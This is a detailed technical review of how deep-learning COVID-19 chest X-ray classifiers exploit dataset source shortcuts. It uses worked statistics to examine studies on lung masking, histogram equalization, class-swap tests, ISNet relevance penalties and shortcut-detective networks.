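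Taking the negatives from the same region is not enough to prevent this. In *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning*, Pedrosa, Aresta and colleagues (2022) combined Valencia positives from 2020 with negatives from PadChest, which come from a single Valencian hospital between 2009 and 2017. A ResNet-18 retrained on this mixture had an internal AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, but an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.62 on X-rays from a Portuguese hospital that supplied both classes.

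### The class-swap test

Dhont and colleagues trained each network on one exchanged dataset and tested it on the other. VGG19, trained on Valencia positives and RSNA negatives, had a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.42 on COVIDx positives and Valencia negatives. With 300 images per class, a recall of 0.42 means 126 true positives. At a precision of 0.30, the network flagged 420 images in total, so it labelled 294 of the 300 Valencia negatives as infected.

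The same calculation for the other networks gives the share of Valencia test images that each one labelled COVID-19. This share varied with which training images came from the Valencia data.

| Network | Uninfected patients, after training with Valencia as positives | Infected patients, after training with Valencia as negatives | Uninfected / infected patients, after training on both Valencia classes |
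|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 98% | 5% | 28% / 71% |
| ResNet50 | 95% | 8% | 23% / 66% |
| InceptionV3 | 98% | 4% | 35% / 65% |
| DenseNet201 | 100% | 4% | 19% / 59% |

Networks whose Valencia training images were all positive flagged nearly every uninfected patient from there as infected, and networks whose Valencia training images were all negative missed nearly every infected one. Networks trained on both classes from Valencia did much better on the same images, so it was possible to classify these patients.

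Dhont and colleagues describe the recalls of 0.04 to 0.08 as worse than random. Recall alone can't show that, because a network that labels everything negative has a recall of 0 without having learned anything wrong. Precision is better evidence. With classes of equal size, random answers give a precision of about 0.5, and all eight class-swap results were below that, at 0.10 to 0.44.

However, only the Valencia images, half of each test set, switched classes between training and testing. The other 300 images came from sources absent from training. The networks classified 42% to 80% of the COVIDx positives and 17% to 45% of the RSNA negatives as positive, which is why overall accuracy was 22% to 46% rather than close to zero.

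A network's labels for images from an unfamiliar source can be largely accidental. COVID-Net had labelled almost every Turin image negative. But in *COVIDGR dataset and COVID-SDNet methodology for predicting COVID-19*, Tabik, Sevillano-García and colleagues (2020) tested a version of it on patients from a hospital in Granada, and it labelled 425 of the 426 uninfected patients positive.

### The same networks with masked lungs

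Dhont and colleagues next applied lung masking to every image, then retrained and retested the four standard networks. On COVIDx, the internal scores changed little overall. VGG19's precision fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and its recall from 0.85 to 0.80, while ResNet50's recall rose from 0.77 to 0.87. Average recall over the four networks was 0.83 both before and after masking.

The published precision and recall also give the approximate accuracy for each combination of training and test data. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy for whole images, then for masked ones.

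| Training data | Test data | VGG19 | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 | DenseNet201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | COVIDx | 92 / 89 | 88 / 92 | 91 / 89 | 92 / 91 |
| COVIDx | Valencia | 55 / 58 | 59 / 63 | 59 / 59 | 58 / 65 |
| Valencia | Valencia | 72 / 67 | 71 / 68 | 65 / 65 | 70 / 65 |
| Valencia | COVIDx | 60 / 68 | 59 / 66 | 63 / 65 | 72 / 72 |

A lot of source signal evidently survived masking. On the same 600 masked COVIDx images, the networks trained on COVIDx classified about 90% correctly, and those trained on Valencia data 65% to 72%. On masked Valencia images, the COVIDx-trained networks did slightly worse than the others. Some of their advantage on COVIDx could come from duplicates, though. Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues (2020), in *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets*, found two entries with almost identical patient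 notes in an earlier version of COVIDx, and warned that the same case may appear more than once.

Masking seemed to help a little on new sources. For the COVIDx-trained networks, recall on the Valencia test rose from 0.48 to 0.64 for ResNet50 and from 0.55 to 0.71 for DenseNet201. It fell slightly for VGG19 (0.44 to 0.43) and InceptionV3 (0.55 to 0.51), but both produced fewer false alarms. Accuracy improved for three of the four networks in each direction (COVIDx to Valencia and the reverse) and fell for none. DenseNet201's scores on COVIDx after training on Valencia data are identical in both published tables, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

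These gains are uncertain because the group reports only one result per network. With 600 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and retraining the same network can also change the result. In 25 runs on the Granada data, Tabik and colleagues found that a ResNet50's recall had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points, although their test sets were much smaller. The improvement for DenseNet201 is probably real, but the 3-point gain for VGG19 could easily be noise.

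The Valencia results also help in judging whether masks remove signs of disease. Both classes come from the same image bank, so a drop in accuracy there is more likely to mean that masking removed such signs. Accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points for three networks and hardly at all for InceptionV3. These drops are small, and some of the loss could come from removing a shortcut within the image bank. Tabik and colleagues found no loss when they cropped the Granada images with a 2.5% margin, with ResNet50's accuracy at 74.3% before cropping and 74.6% after.

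### Was it the overall pixel values?

Dhont and colleagues concluded that the bias came from differences in overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, "rather than embedded text or symbols". Their evidence does not establish that these differences caused the bias.

Masking rules out text beside the lungs as the cause of the high scores on masked images, but it doesn't show that the networks didn't use text in whole images. The group's explanation maps suggest that they did, since the most influential regions in whole images were frequently outside the lungs and often in places where text can appear. When one shortcut is removed, a network may use another that works almost as well.

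Masking also leaves differences other than pixel values. The outline of the mask shows the size and shape of the lungs, which depend on the patient's build and position and on how the hospital frames its images. Wires and letters that lie over the lungs remain visible. Severity may also differ between sources, because Tabik and colleagues describe the patients in the Cohen collection, one of COVIDx's sources of positives, as mostly severe cases. A classifier could therefore use very white lungs to separate many COVIDx positives from healthy RSNA patients without any source signal, though this would help less with the RSNA images that show other pneumonia.

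Equalization should have removed most differences in the overall distribution of greys. But if the group equalized the whole image before masking, as the order of their description suggests, the greys inside the lungs could still depend on the framing. Suppose a lung pixel is brighter than 30% of the image. Equalization gives it a value of about 0.30 × 255 = 77. If another hospital's image includes extra abdomen, which is bright and fills a fifth of the frame, the same pixel is brighter than only 24% of the image and gets a value of about 61. Masking then hides the abdomen, but the lung pixel keeps its lower value.

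The group didn't repeat the class-swap test on masked images. If the networks had still flagged nearly every uninfected Valencia patient, severity could not have been the reason. Without that result, the evidence for source signal inside the lungs comes from the gap between COVIDx and Valencia, which is less direct.

Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, tested the role of pixel values more directly. They tried to identify which of five sources a COVIDx image came from, using only its grey-level histogram. They then did the same with features from three image networks. In each case the final classifier was a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the features turned into a probability. They repeated the test using only COVID-19 images, with a collection from Chinese hospitals as an additional source. These are the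 average AUCs for whole images, then for images that were both masked and equalized:

| Features | All COVIDx images | COVID-19 images only |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-level histogram | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.83 / 0.75 |
| DenseNet trained on photographs | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.97 / 0.91 |
| DenseNet trained on X-rays | 0.93 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 0.88 |
| COVID-Net | 0.89 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.85 |

The scores for COVID-19 images alone are clearer evidence because all those patients have the same diagnosis. An AUC of 0.91 after masking and equalization is strong evidence that images from different sources still looked different, although differences in disease severity may have contributed.

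The histogram was a much weaker clue than the network features, particularly after preprocessing. Most of the remaining signal therefore seems to be in how the greys are arranged, which includes noise and sharpness as well as the shape of the lungs. This contradicts Dhont and colleagues if "overall pixel values" means the general range or balance of greys, but it is compatible with their looser use of the phrase, which includes noise. Even the histogram of a masked image may reflect more than brightness, since the number of black pixels depends on how much of the picture the lungs fill.

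Trivedi and colleagues found a similar pattern to Dhont and colleagues on new data. They trained classifiers on COVIDx to separate normal, pneumonia and COVID-19 images, and tested them on 31,530 X-rays from the Chinese hospitals. Masking and equalization together raised the average AUC from 0.55–0.64 to 0.63–0.67, depending on the features. The average AUC on COVIDx itself was still 0.89–0.94. As in Turin, the two steps were never tested separately.

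The group got better results by changing the training instead of the images. In their method, called feature disentanglement, a network learns features that minimise

(error in naming the disease) − λ × (error in naming the source),

so it is penalised for keeping features that reveal the source, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With unprocessed images, this gave an AUC of 0.67 to 0.73 on the Chinese data. The measured source signal fell almost to chance, but that figure is probably too low, because in COVIDx any feature that detects the disease also helps to identify the source.

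### Why the scores on Valencia data were low

Networks trained and tested on masked Valencia images had recalls of 0.56 to 0.71 and precisions of 0.65 to 0.69. Differences between archives affect these scores much less than they affect the COVIDx scores, but the Valencia scores also depend on which patients the hospitals X-rayed and how accurate the labels were.

Many infected patients have few visible signs of disease. Tabik and colleagues measured how this affects recall on the Granada data, where all the images came from one machine and showed the same view. Their best method detected 98% of severe cases, 87% of moderate ones, 62% of mild ones, and 28% of patients who had a positive PCR test but whose X-rays looked normal to radiologists. Its recall over all 426 positives was 73%, but it would have been 98% on a dataset with only severe cases.

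The Valencia data probably include many such patients. In Pedrosa and colleagues' study, two radiologists looked at a sample containing 41 Valencia positives, with all lettering blacked out, and judged only 19% of the positives clearly indicative of COVID-19. Counting uncertain cases as positive raised this to 75%, but then 70% of the images they flagged came from people without a COVID-19 diagnosis. Among the group's networks that were not trained on images from the Portuguese hospital, the best had an AUC there of below 0.6 in the emergency department and about 0.8 on one type of machine used in the wards and intensive care, where patients tend to be sicker.

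PCR tests rarely give a positive result for someone who isn't infected, but they miss some infections. The positive labels are therefore mostly right, and the missed infections lower measured precision but do not directly lower measured recall. Precision falls because when a network correctly flags an infected patient whose test was negative, the result is counted as a false positive.

de la Iglesia Vayá, Saborit and colleagues (2020) give an example in *BIMCV COVID-19+*, their description of the Valencia data. A man had an X-ray on 17 March 2020 that the radiologist reported as suspicious for COVID-19. His PCR tests that day and the next were negative, and a third on 20 March was positive. Under Dhont and colleagues' same-day rule, this X-ray would count as negative.

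With masked images, VGG19 flagged about 287 people in the test set, 195 of whom had positive tests, giving a precision of 0.68. If 15% of the 300 patients with negative tests were in fact infected, and VGG19 flagged them at the same rate as those with positive tests, about 29 more of the people it flagged would be infected. Its true precision would then be 224/287 = 0.78. Wrong labels in the training data could also have lowered recall by teaching the networks that some images with clear signs of COVID-19 were negative.

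Doctors' accuracy varies just as widely depending on the patients. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting*, an expert radiologist read X-rays from 680 emergency patients in early 2020 with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 81%. Two residents reading together reached 75% and 58%. *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence for chest radiographs* describes a group that was much harder to diagnose, in which 65% of the readable X-rays from PCR-positive people looked normal. A chest radiologist's sensitivity in that group was at most 30%, and a commercial-style AI system, CAD4COVID-XRay, had an AUC of 0.60. A recall of 0.56 to 0.71 may therefore be close to the highest achievable on the Valencia images.

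Performance is still too low for screening. Dhont and colleagues calculated that if the Valencia-trained networks had to find 90% of infected patients in COVIDx, their precision on whole images would be 0.51 to 0.58. At that precision, they would also flag 65% to 86% of uninfected patients.

Even these modest scores may partly reflect shortcuts. The Valencia images come from 11 hospitals, and Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found that signs of COVID-19 were least common in PA images of standing patients and most common in AP images. A network could therefore use position to guess who was ill. Masking would not entirely prevent this, because position also changes the shape of the lungs. The effect is probably small outside the lungs, since Zhang and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.525 from Valencia images with boxes covering the lungs.

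## An external test in which lung masking helped

Dhont and colleagues found that masking improved accuracy on new sources for most of their networks, but some of the gains were small enough to be noise. A study by Bassi and Attux at the University of Campinas in Brazil provides stronger evidence for masking. They first posted it in April 2021, and the results were unchanged in the November 2022 journal version. They doubted that tests on images without lungs reveal much about ordinary classifiers, so they trained one network with masking and one without, and tested both on images from hospitals absent from training.

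### Two networks, one with a mask

In the masked network, a U-Net first estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to the lungs. The network then multiplies the X-ray by these probabilities and normalizes the result, which a DenseNet201 classifies as normal, other pneumonia or COVID-19. The comparison network is a DenseNet201 on its own.

This mask is softer than the usual kind and can leave a faint trace of the background. For example, a pixel outside the lungs with a probability of 0.02 keeps 2% of its brightness instead of going to zero. On 150 test images, the U-Net had a mean intersection over union of 0.864, which corresponds to a Dice coefficient of about 0.93. Most of its mistakes were bright patches over the stomach's air bubble and behind the heart.

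The training data came from a typical mix of sources. All 396 COVID-19 images came from the Cohen collection and all 1,295 pneumonia images from the NIH archive. Of the 1,295 normal images, 925 came from the NIH archive and the rest from Montgomery County and Shenzhen. Bassi and Attux left out children because the youngest COVID-19 patient was 20, and a network could have learned to rule out COVID-19 in children. They also converted every image to greyscale, since some had a slight colour tint.

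Both networks received equalized images and the same training, first on ordinary photographs, then on the NIH archive and finally on the COVID-19 data. Equalization therefore can't explain a difference between them, and the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of masking. The only other difference is that the network with masking also has a normalization step after the mask. During training, this step rescales each image using the average and spread of its small batch, which adds some randomness that can help a network generalize. Bassi and Attux accept that this step may have contributed to the result.

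### Seven more correct answers

The external test had 50 COVID-19 images from Hannover Medical School, and 50 pneumonia and 50 normal images from CheXpert, the Stanford collection.

| True class | Correct, masked | Correct, unmasked | Labelled COVID-19, masked | Labelled COVID-19, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 38 | 43 | 5 | 7 |
| Other pneumonia | 32 | 24 | 10 | 12 |
| COVID-19 | 48 | 44 | 48 | 44 |
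| All 150 images | 118 (78.7%) | 111 (74.0%) | 63 | 63 |

Masking raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, or seven images. The masked network did better on both diseases but worse on normal lungs.

Bassi and Attux estimated the uncertainty with a Bayesian model that initially treats all possible error rates as equally likely, which in effect adds one imaginary image to each of the nine combinations of true and predicted class. The estimated accuracy with masking is (118 + 3)/(150 + 9) = 76.1%, with a 95% interval of 69.5% to 82.6%. Without masking, it is 114/159 = 71.7%, with an interval of 64.6% to 78.6%.

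The intervals overlap for most of their length, though this doesn't mean that the networks are equally good. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a probability of about 80% that the masked network is better on such images. A paired test would be more informative, because both networks were tested on the same images, but the paper doesn't show which images each one misclassified. The counts do show that the masked network correctly classified at least 12 images that the other missed (eight pneumonia, four COVID-19) and misclassified at least five normal images that the other got right. If these were the only differences, McNemar's test would give p = 0.14, and any further differences would raise that value.

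The evidence may be stronger for the narrower question of whether an image shows COVID-19. The masked network classified 133 images correctly and the unmasked one 125. If the masked network was also right about all 125 of those images, the difference would be significant (p = 0.008), but the published counts don't show whether it was.

The AUCs were closer, at 0.917 with masking and 0.906 without. Bassi and Attux calculated these by averaging the AUCs for each pair of the three classes. AUC measures only ranking, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from a change in the cutoffs between classes. The unmasked network classified only 24 images as pneumonia, all correctly, so it probably predicted pneumonia too rarely. Bassi and Attux also trained each network only once, and a second run could have changed a difference of seven images.

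### Hannover positives, Stanford negatives

Both networks did much worse than in internal tests, where Bassi and Attux's masked network had scored above 90%. But the external test dataset itself mixed sources, so a network could still benefit from distinguishing Hannover images from Stanford images.

The Hannover images came from the Cohen collection, like the positives used in training. Bassi and Attux split the collection by place to avoid the overlap common between public datasets, and only three of its other images came from Germany. But images from one collection may share traits, such as the effects of file conversion. The negatives came mostly from large American archives in training and entirely from one such archive in the test. A network that had learned to tell the Cohen collection from those archives might therefore have done well in both training and testing.

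Whether such a shortcut helps depends partly on luck. A network that Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained on Hannover positives and NIH negatives labelled 88% of CheXpert's pneumonia images as COVID-19. Bassi and Attux's networks gave that label to only 20% to 24% of their pneumonia images.

The normal and pneumonia images are less exposed to this problem. Both sets came from CheXpert, so recognising the source doesn't help to separate the two classes. The masked network classified 70 of these 100 images correctly, and the unmasked one 67. The masked network also got four more of the Hannover images right, but a source signal may have helped there.

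Bassi and Attux used 87 more images from Hannover and CheXpert to choose the training settings and the final version of each network. The test hospitals therefore influenced the networks, even though none of their images were in the training data. This probably raised both scores.

The second detail may have favoured masking. Bassi and Attux added black bars to the edges of the external images to make them square, but not to the training images. The unmasked network had therefore not been trained on images with these bars, while the masked network had been trained on images that were black around the lungs. Testing on X-rays of uninfected patients from Hannover, prepared like the training images, would have removed both this problem and the source problem.

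### Relevance maps and radiologists' scores

To see what the networks used, Bassi and Attux applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the score for one class and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. If a_j is an input, w_jk its weight in neuron k, and R_k the relevance of that neuron, the input receives

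R_j = Σ_k (w_jk a_j / Σ_i w_ik a_i) R_k.

For example, if three inputs contributed 6, 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 5, they receive relevances of 3, 1.5 and 0.5. At the end, every pixel has a value, so the map is much finer than a Grad-CAM map. The value is positive if the pixel counted for the class and negative if it counted against it.

Bassi and Attux show relevance maps from both networks for one Hannover image. The masked network gave COVID-19 a probability of 89.6%, with almost all the relevance inside the lungs. The unmasked network also classified the image correctly, but with a probability of 46.2% and some relevance outside the lungs. As usual with masked images, the masked network's map mainly confirms that the masking worked. The other map is consistent with the unmasked network using the background, but it is only one example.

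They also compared the masked network's maps with radiologists' Brixia scores, which rate the severity of disease in six lung zones from 0 to 3 each, for a maximum of 18. They used three X-rays of one 72-year-old man, from his first, fourth and fifth days in hospital. On the first day his score was 1, and the network wrongly labelled the image normal. As his score rose, the network's probability for COVID-19 reached 65.9% on the fourth day and 73.5% on the fifth. The zones with high scores mostly had high relevance in the maps too, although on the fifth day one zone with the maximum score counted against COVID-19 because the network associated it with other pneumonia.

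Bassi and Attux conclude that the network and radiologists look for the same signs. Three images of one patient are too few to support that conclusion, and all three were in the training data. The images do offer a little evidence that the network responded to visible disease, because the probability rose as the patient got worse. They presumably came from the same hospital, so differences between image sources alone are unlikely to explain the rise. But equipment and positioning can also change as a patient gets worse.

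### When internal and external scores disagree

A larger study had found the opposite effect. Rahman, Khandakar and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the effect of image enhancement techniques on COVID-19 detection*, compared whole and masked images using 18,479 X-rays. All the negatives came from the RSNA set and all 3,616 positives from elsewhere, mostly the Valencia region. They tested seven networks with five ways of adjusting the grey levels and with no adjustment. Each figure in the table is the accuracy of the best network for that combination on an internal test.

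| Grey-level adjustment | Whole images | Masked lungs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| Histogram equalization | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| CLAHE | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| Gamma correction | 96.3% | 95.1% |

Masking lowered the best accuracy in all four rows, and with the other two adjustments, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Gamma correction, which raises each grey value to a power, gave the highest scores. The study also separates the effect of equalization from that of masking, which few others do. Equalization slightly raised internal accuracy for both kinds of image, so there is no sign that it removed a shortcut the networks relied on.

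Bassi and Attux think the two studies disagree about masking because one test was internal and the other external. To see how this could happen, suppose an unmasked network classifies 60% of images by their source and the other 40% by the lungs, and that its lung-based predictions are right 70% of the time. In the internal test, the source always predicts the class, so the network scores 60 + 28 = 88%. At a new hospital that supplies both classes, source-based predictions are right only half the time, so it scores 30 + 28 = 58%.

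Now suppose that masking reduces the share of images in which the network follows the source to 30%, but also removes a few signs of disease, so the network is right only 68% of the time when it follows the lungs. Internal accuracy falls to 30 + 47.6 = 77.6%, but accuracy at the new hospital rises to 15 + 47.6 = 62.6%.

The two studies don't prove that this is what happened, because they used different data and Bassi and Attux don't report internal scores for both of their networks. In Rahman and colleagues' results, the loss also depended on the network. A small network trained from scratch fell from 91.3% to 87.0% on images without grey-level adjustment, while DenseNet201, the classifier that Bassi and Attux used, rose from 92.7% to 92.8%.

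In a review of the paper, Nishio (2021) suggested that poor masks for badly diseased lungs could be another cause of the drop. Nearly half of the test images were normal, so the average segmentation score could be good even if those masks were poor. If poor masks were the main cause, masking should lower external scores too. Rahman and colleagues ran no external test, but considered the masked results more reliable because the heat maps highlighted the lungs.

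High internal scores after preprocessing are even less informative when there is no comparison with untreated images. In *Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model*, Swaraj and Verma applied equalization and lung masking to 2,470 COVIDx images, 470 of them positive. They tried plain equalization and CLAHE on three images and chose plain equalization because CLAHE also brightened the bones. A VGG16 then turned each image into 1,024 numbers, which a second classifier used to make the diagnosis. Accuracy was 98.9% for COVID-19 and averaged 96.4% over the three classes.

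Part of this success probably comes from the test procedure. Swaraj and Verma balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by blending similar real ones, before splitting the data into training and test sets. As a result, 530 of the 1,000 "COVID-19" test cases were artificial, and many must have been blends of training examples. The VGG16 had also trained on 60% of the real images. On images held out from its training, its accuracy was only 87.3%.

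### Penalizing attention to the background

Bassi later helped develop a method that discourages a network from using the background without removing it from the image. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, call the result ISNet. During training, they make an LRP map for each class and penalize relevance outside the lungs. Training minimises

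(1 − P) × (classification error) + P × (heat-map penalty),

where P, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the penalty. To calculate the main part of the penalty, they ignore the signs in the map and divide it by the average relevance inside the lungs. They then summarise the background in one number r, giving extra weight to its strongest points so that a small marker still counts. With their usual setting, the penalty is ln(1 + r), which is zero only if the background has no influence. A second term stops the relevance inside the lungs from vanishing or growing without limit.

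The maps have to cover every class because a network can use a marker indirectly. A letter typical of COVID-19 images could lower the scores for normal and pneumonia without raising the score for COVID-19, and a map for COVID-19 alone would miss this. Training therefore slows as the number of classes grows. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of maps to one or two per image. After training, an ISNet needs neither maps nor masks and runs as fast as an ordinary classifier.

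Bassi and colleagues first tested the method with an artificial shortcut, adding a different geometric shape to the background of the training X-rays for each class. An ordinary DenseNet121 had an average F1 of 0.775 when the test images had the shapes for their own classes, 0.434 without shapes and 0.195 when they had the shapes for the wrong classes. A network with masked lungs scored about 0.62 in all three tests, and ISNet scored 0.775 in all three. This is clean evidence that masking can block a shortcut in the background, because the researchers knew what the shortcut was and could reverse it.

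They then trained the networks on a mixed-source COVID-19 dataset without added shapes and tested them on 3,180 images from other hospitals:

| | Ordinary network | Masked lungs | ISNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.546 | 0.645 | 0.773 |
| AUC | 0.808 | 0.833 | 0.952 |
| COVID-19 images found, of 1,515 | 1,390 | 1,271 | 1,266 |
| Other images labelled COVID-19, of 1,665 | 751 | 485 | 7 |

This result supports masking more strongly than the 150-image test did. The 95% intervals for F1 don't overlap, and masking removed more than a third of the false alarms, although the network also missed more infected patients.

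In a tuberculosis experiment in the same paper, the ordinary network had the highest F1 on the internal test but the lowest AUC on the external test. Its average internal F1 was above 0.985, compared with 0.955 with lung masking and 0.974 for ISNet. The external AUC was 0.576 for the ordinary network, 0.667 with lung masking and 0.809 for ISNet. Masking helped the external F1 less clearly, raising it only from 0.566 to 0.576.

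ISNet's COVID-19 result is suspiciously good. It detected 84% of the infected patients with only seven false positives, a far lower false-positive rate than an expert radiologist had on emergency patients' X-rays. Doctors usually find it harder to tell one pneumonia from another than to tell pneumonia from a normal X-ray, but ISNet labelled 157 of the 370 normal images as pneumonia and only 4 of the 1,295 pneumonia images as COVID-19.

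The test classes probably came from different sources again, since the numbers of normal and pneumonia images match those Bassi and Attux had taken from Montgomery County and Shenzhen and from the NIH archive. ISNet's penalty doesn't apply to contrast, noise or sharpness inside the lungs, so the network could have used any of these to recognise the COVID-19 images.

That alone doesn't explain why ISNet did so much better than the masked network, which was given the same lung regions. Bassi and colleagues suggest that a network trained on masked images may rely partly on the outline of the lungs, which could make it less accurate on images from new hospitals.

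## What still identifies the source inside the lungs

Neither lung masking nor ISNet's penalty removes differences in contrast or sharpness inside the lungs. Contrast is how much the greys of different tissues differ, and sharpness is how abruptly the greys change at an edge. Both depend on the detector, the exposure settings and the manufacturer's software, so they vary between hospitals. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) call them intrinsic shortcuts and test whether they could reveal the label in COVID-19 datasets. Signs of disease also consist of contrasts and edges, so nobody can cut these cues out of an image as they could a side marker.

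### How a shortcut detective qualifies

A source-classification test can show that a network recognises which archive an image came from, but not which feature it uses. A shortcut detective is a network trained to respond to one chosen feature. It never trains on the dataset it is used to examine, so it cannot learn that dataset's lettering or equipment.

To train the contrast detectors, the group took 46,894 X-rays without any findings from MIMIC-CXR, an archive from a Boston hospital, and split them at random into two equal halves. They changed the contrast of one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because the split was random and none of the X-rays showed disease, the changed contrast was the only systematic difference. They trained sharpness detectors the same way. For each kind, they tried five network designs, from VGG16 to more recent ones, and combined five trained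 networks per design.

Each model for detecting differences in contrast or sharpness then had to pass two tests on 25,317 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group. The infected and uninfected patients there came from the same hospitals in the same months of 2020, so their images should not differ in contrast or sharpness. In the first test, the model had to separate the two classes no better than about chance, with an AUC close to 0.5. A higher score would have meant that it responded to COVID-19 itself. In the second test, the researchers deliberately changed the contrast or sharpness of one class, and the model had to separate the classes almost perfectly.

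The contrast detectors scored 0.47 to 0.49 in the first test, and the sharpness detectors scored 0.49 to 0.56. All of them scored perfectly in the second test, which was easy because the researchers altered the images with the same procedure as in training. This result shows that the detectors can pick up this particular alteration, but they could still miss other differences in contrast or sharpness between images from real hospitals.

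### Contrast and sharpness in COVIDx

The group then ran the detectives on several datasets, with the positives as one class and the negatives as the other. These are the AUCs for the DenseNet version:

| Dataset | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Valencia image bank | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| University of Wisconsin hospitals | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| MIDRC, a public collection from many hospitals | 0.45 | 0.53 |
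| Real and computer-generated X-rays | 0.37 | 0.05 |

COVIDx stands out among the COVID-19 datasets because its positives and negatives differ so much in contrast and sharpness that a network trained only on altered Boston X-rays can separate them fairly well. The last row is a side test without COVID-19 images. An AUC of 0.05 there is as informative as 0.95, because the network separates the two groups equally well but ranks them in reverse order.

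By the group's own criterion for a shortcut, an AUC significantly different from 0.5, the Valencia, Wisconsin and MIDRC data each have at least one, although the group concludes that they have none. The 95% interval for contrast is 0.55 to 0.57 in the Valencia data and 0.51 to 0.55 in the Wisconsin data, and the interval for sharpness in the MIDRC data is 0.45 to 0.46. The DenseNet sharpness detector had also scored 0.56 in its own first test. With thousands of images, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so it makes more sense to treat anything between about 0.44 and 0.56 as negligible. The AUCs for COVIDx are far outside that range.

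Disease severity could explain part of the COVIDx result. White lungs stand out less from the ribs, so very sick patients may have low-contrast images wherever they are treated. The first exam rules this out only for patients like those at Henry Ford, and many of the COVID-positive patients in COVIDx were probably sicker.

The group also trained two COVID-19 classifiers on datasets of similar size. The one trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its internal test and 0.57 to 0.61 on the Wisconsin, Valencia and MIDRC data. The one trained on Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same external datasets. This is what one would expect if COVIDx contains strong shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the network used contrast and sharpness, since COVIDx has other shortcuts.

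A rough calculation suggests that the two cues, as measured, were not enough for a perfect score. If they were independent within each class and their scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a network that combined the two cues, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81, would reach an AUC of about 0.91. The rest would have to come from other cues, from disease, or from differences in contrast and sharpness that the measurements missed.

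All of these tests used whole images without equalization, and the group left the search for a remedy to future work. A fair test on masked, equalized X-rays would require retraining and re-examining the models, because they were not trained on such images. Equalization would probably remove much of the contrast cue, but not the sharpness cue.

### Two images with the same histogram

Histogram equalization determines how often each grey level occurs in an image, but it has no influence on where the levels occur. Consider two rows of eight pixels that cross the edge of a rib:

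| | Grey levels from left to right |
|---|---|
| Blurred | 0, 0, 85, 85, 170, 170, 255, 255 |
| Sharp | 85, 0, 85, 0, 255, 170, 255, 170 |

Both rows contain each of the four levels twice, so their histograms are identical. The cumulative counts are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the equalization formula maps the four levels to 0, 85, 170 and 255, which are the values they already have, so neither row changes. In the blurred row, the average step between neighbouring pixels is 36 and the largest is 85. In the sharp row, the average is 109 and the largest is 255. A network can tell the rows apart just by measuring these steps, which the first layers of an image network can easily do.

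Where equalization stretches the greys, it stretches faint detail and noise by the same factor, so images from a noisy detector stay noisy. Equalization also cannot create new grey levels, because it moves all pixels of one level to the same new level. If a picture copied from a PDF has only 40 different greys, it will have at most 40 afterwards, with gaps between them that an image from a hospital's own archive may not have.

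Dack and Dai's ResNet-50 identified the source of lung crops, and of images showing only the lungs, heart and large vessels, with an F1 of 0.99. To test how much this depended on the arrangement of the pixels, they shuffled all the pixels in each image, which destroys every pattern but keeps the histogram of grey values. The F1 fell to 0.63 for the crops and 0.58 for the lung-and-heart images, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. The histogram was therefore enough to identify the source in many cases, but the higher scores on the unshuffled images also depended on the arrangement of the pixels.

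When Dack and Dai instead cut the images into patches and shuffled them, the F1 scores were still 0.98 and 0.96. The network evidently didn't need the anatomy to be in the right place, since the texture inside small patches was enough. This fits Dhont and colleagues' conclusion about overall pixel values only if that phrase includes texture.

### Equalizing the whole image before masking

Equalization also generally fails to even out the histogram of the lungs when it is applied to the whole image before masking.

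Let a be the share of the image that the lungs fill. For a grey value v, let F_L(v) be the share of lung pixels at or below v, and F_O(v) the same share for all other pixels. Equalizing the whole image gives a lung pixel with value v a new value of about

255 × [a · F_L(v) + (1 − a) · F_O(v)].

The histogram within the lungs would be even only if the new value were 255 × F_L(v). Because part of the image lies outside the lungs, this requires F_O to equal F_L, meaning that the lungs and the rest of the image have the same mix of greys. In an X-ray they don't, because air-filled lungs are dark and most other tissue is bright.

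If the lungs fill 40% of an image and are darker than everything else, F_O is 0 for every lung pixel, and the lungs end up with values from 0 to 102 instead of 0 to 255. The result also depends on the framing, as in the earlier example with extra abdomen. If black air beside the patient fills 20% of the image and the lungs still fill 40%, the lung values range from 51 to 153.

This may be one reason why Trivedi and colleagues could still partly identify the source of masked, equalized COVID-19 images from their histograms alone.

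Arias-Londoño and colleagues avoided the problem by equalizing only the lung pixels, which gives every patient's lungs the full range from 0 to 255. But if pneumonia whitens both lungs evenly, this also removes the overall whiteness, because it spreads their greys over the same range as those of healthy lungs. Patches that are whiter than the rest of the lung remain visible.

### Processing by the archives

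Some of the source signal comes from how the datasets were processed, not from hospital equipment. Rafferty and Rajan point out that the large public datasets went through different downsampling and contrast normalisation before release, and that most of them don't document these steps. Every image in an archive can therefore carry traces of this processing, inside the lungs as well as outside.

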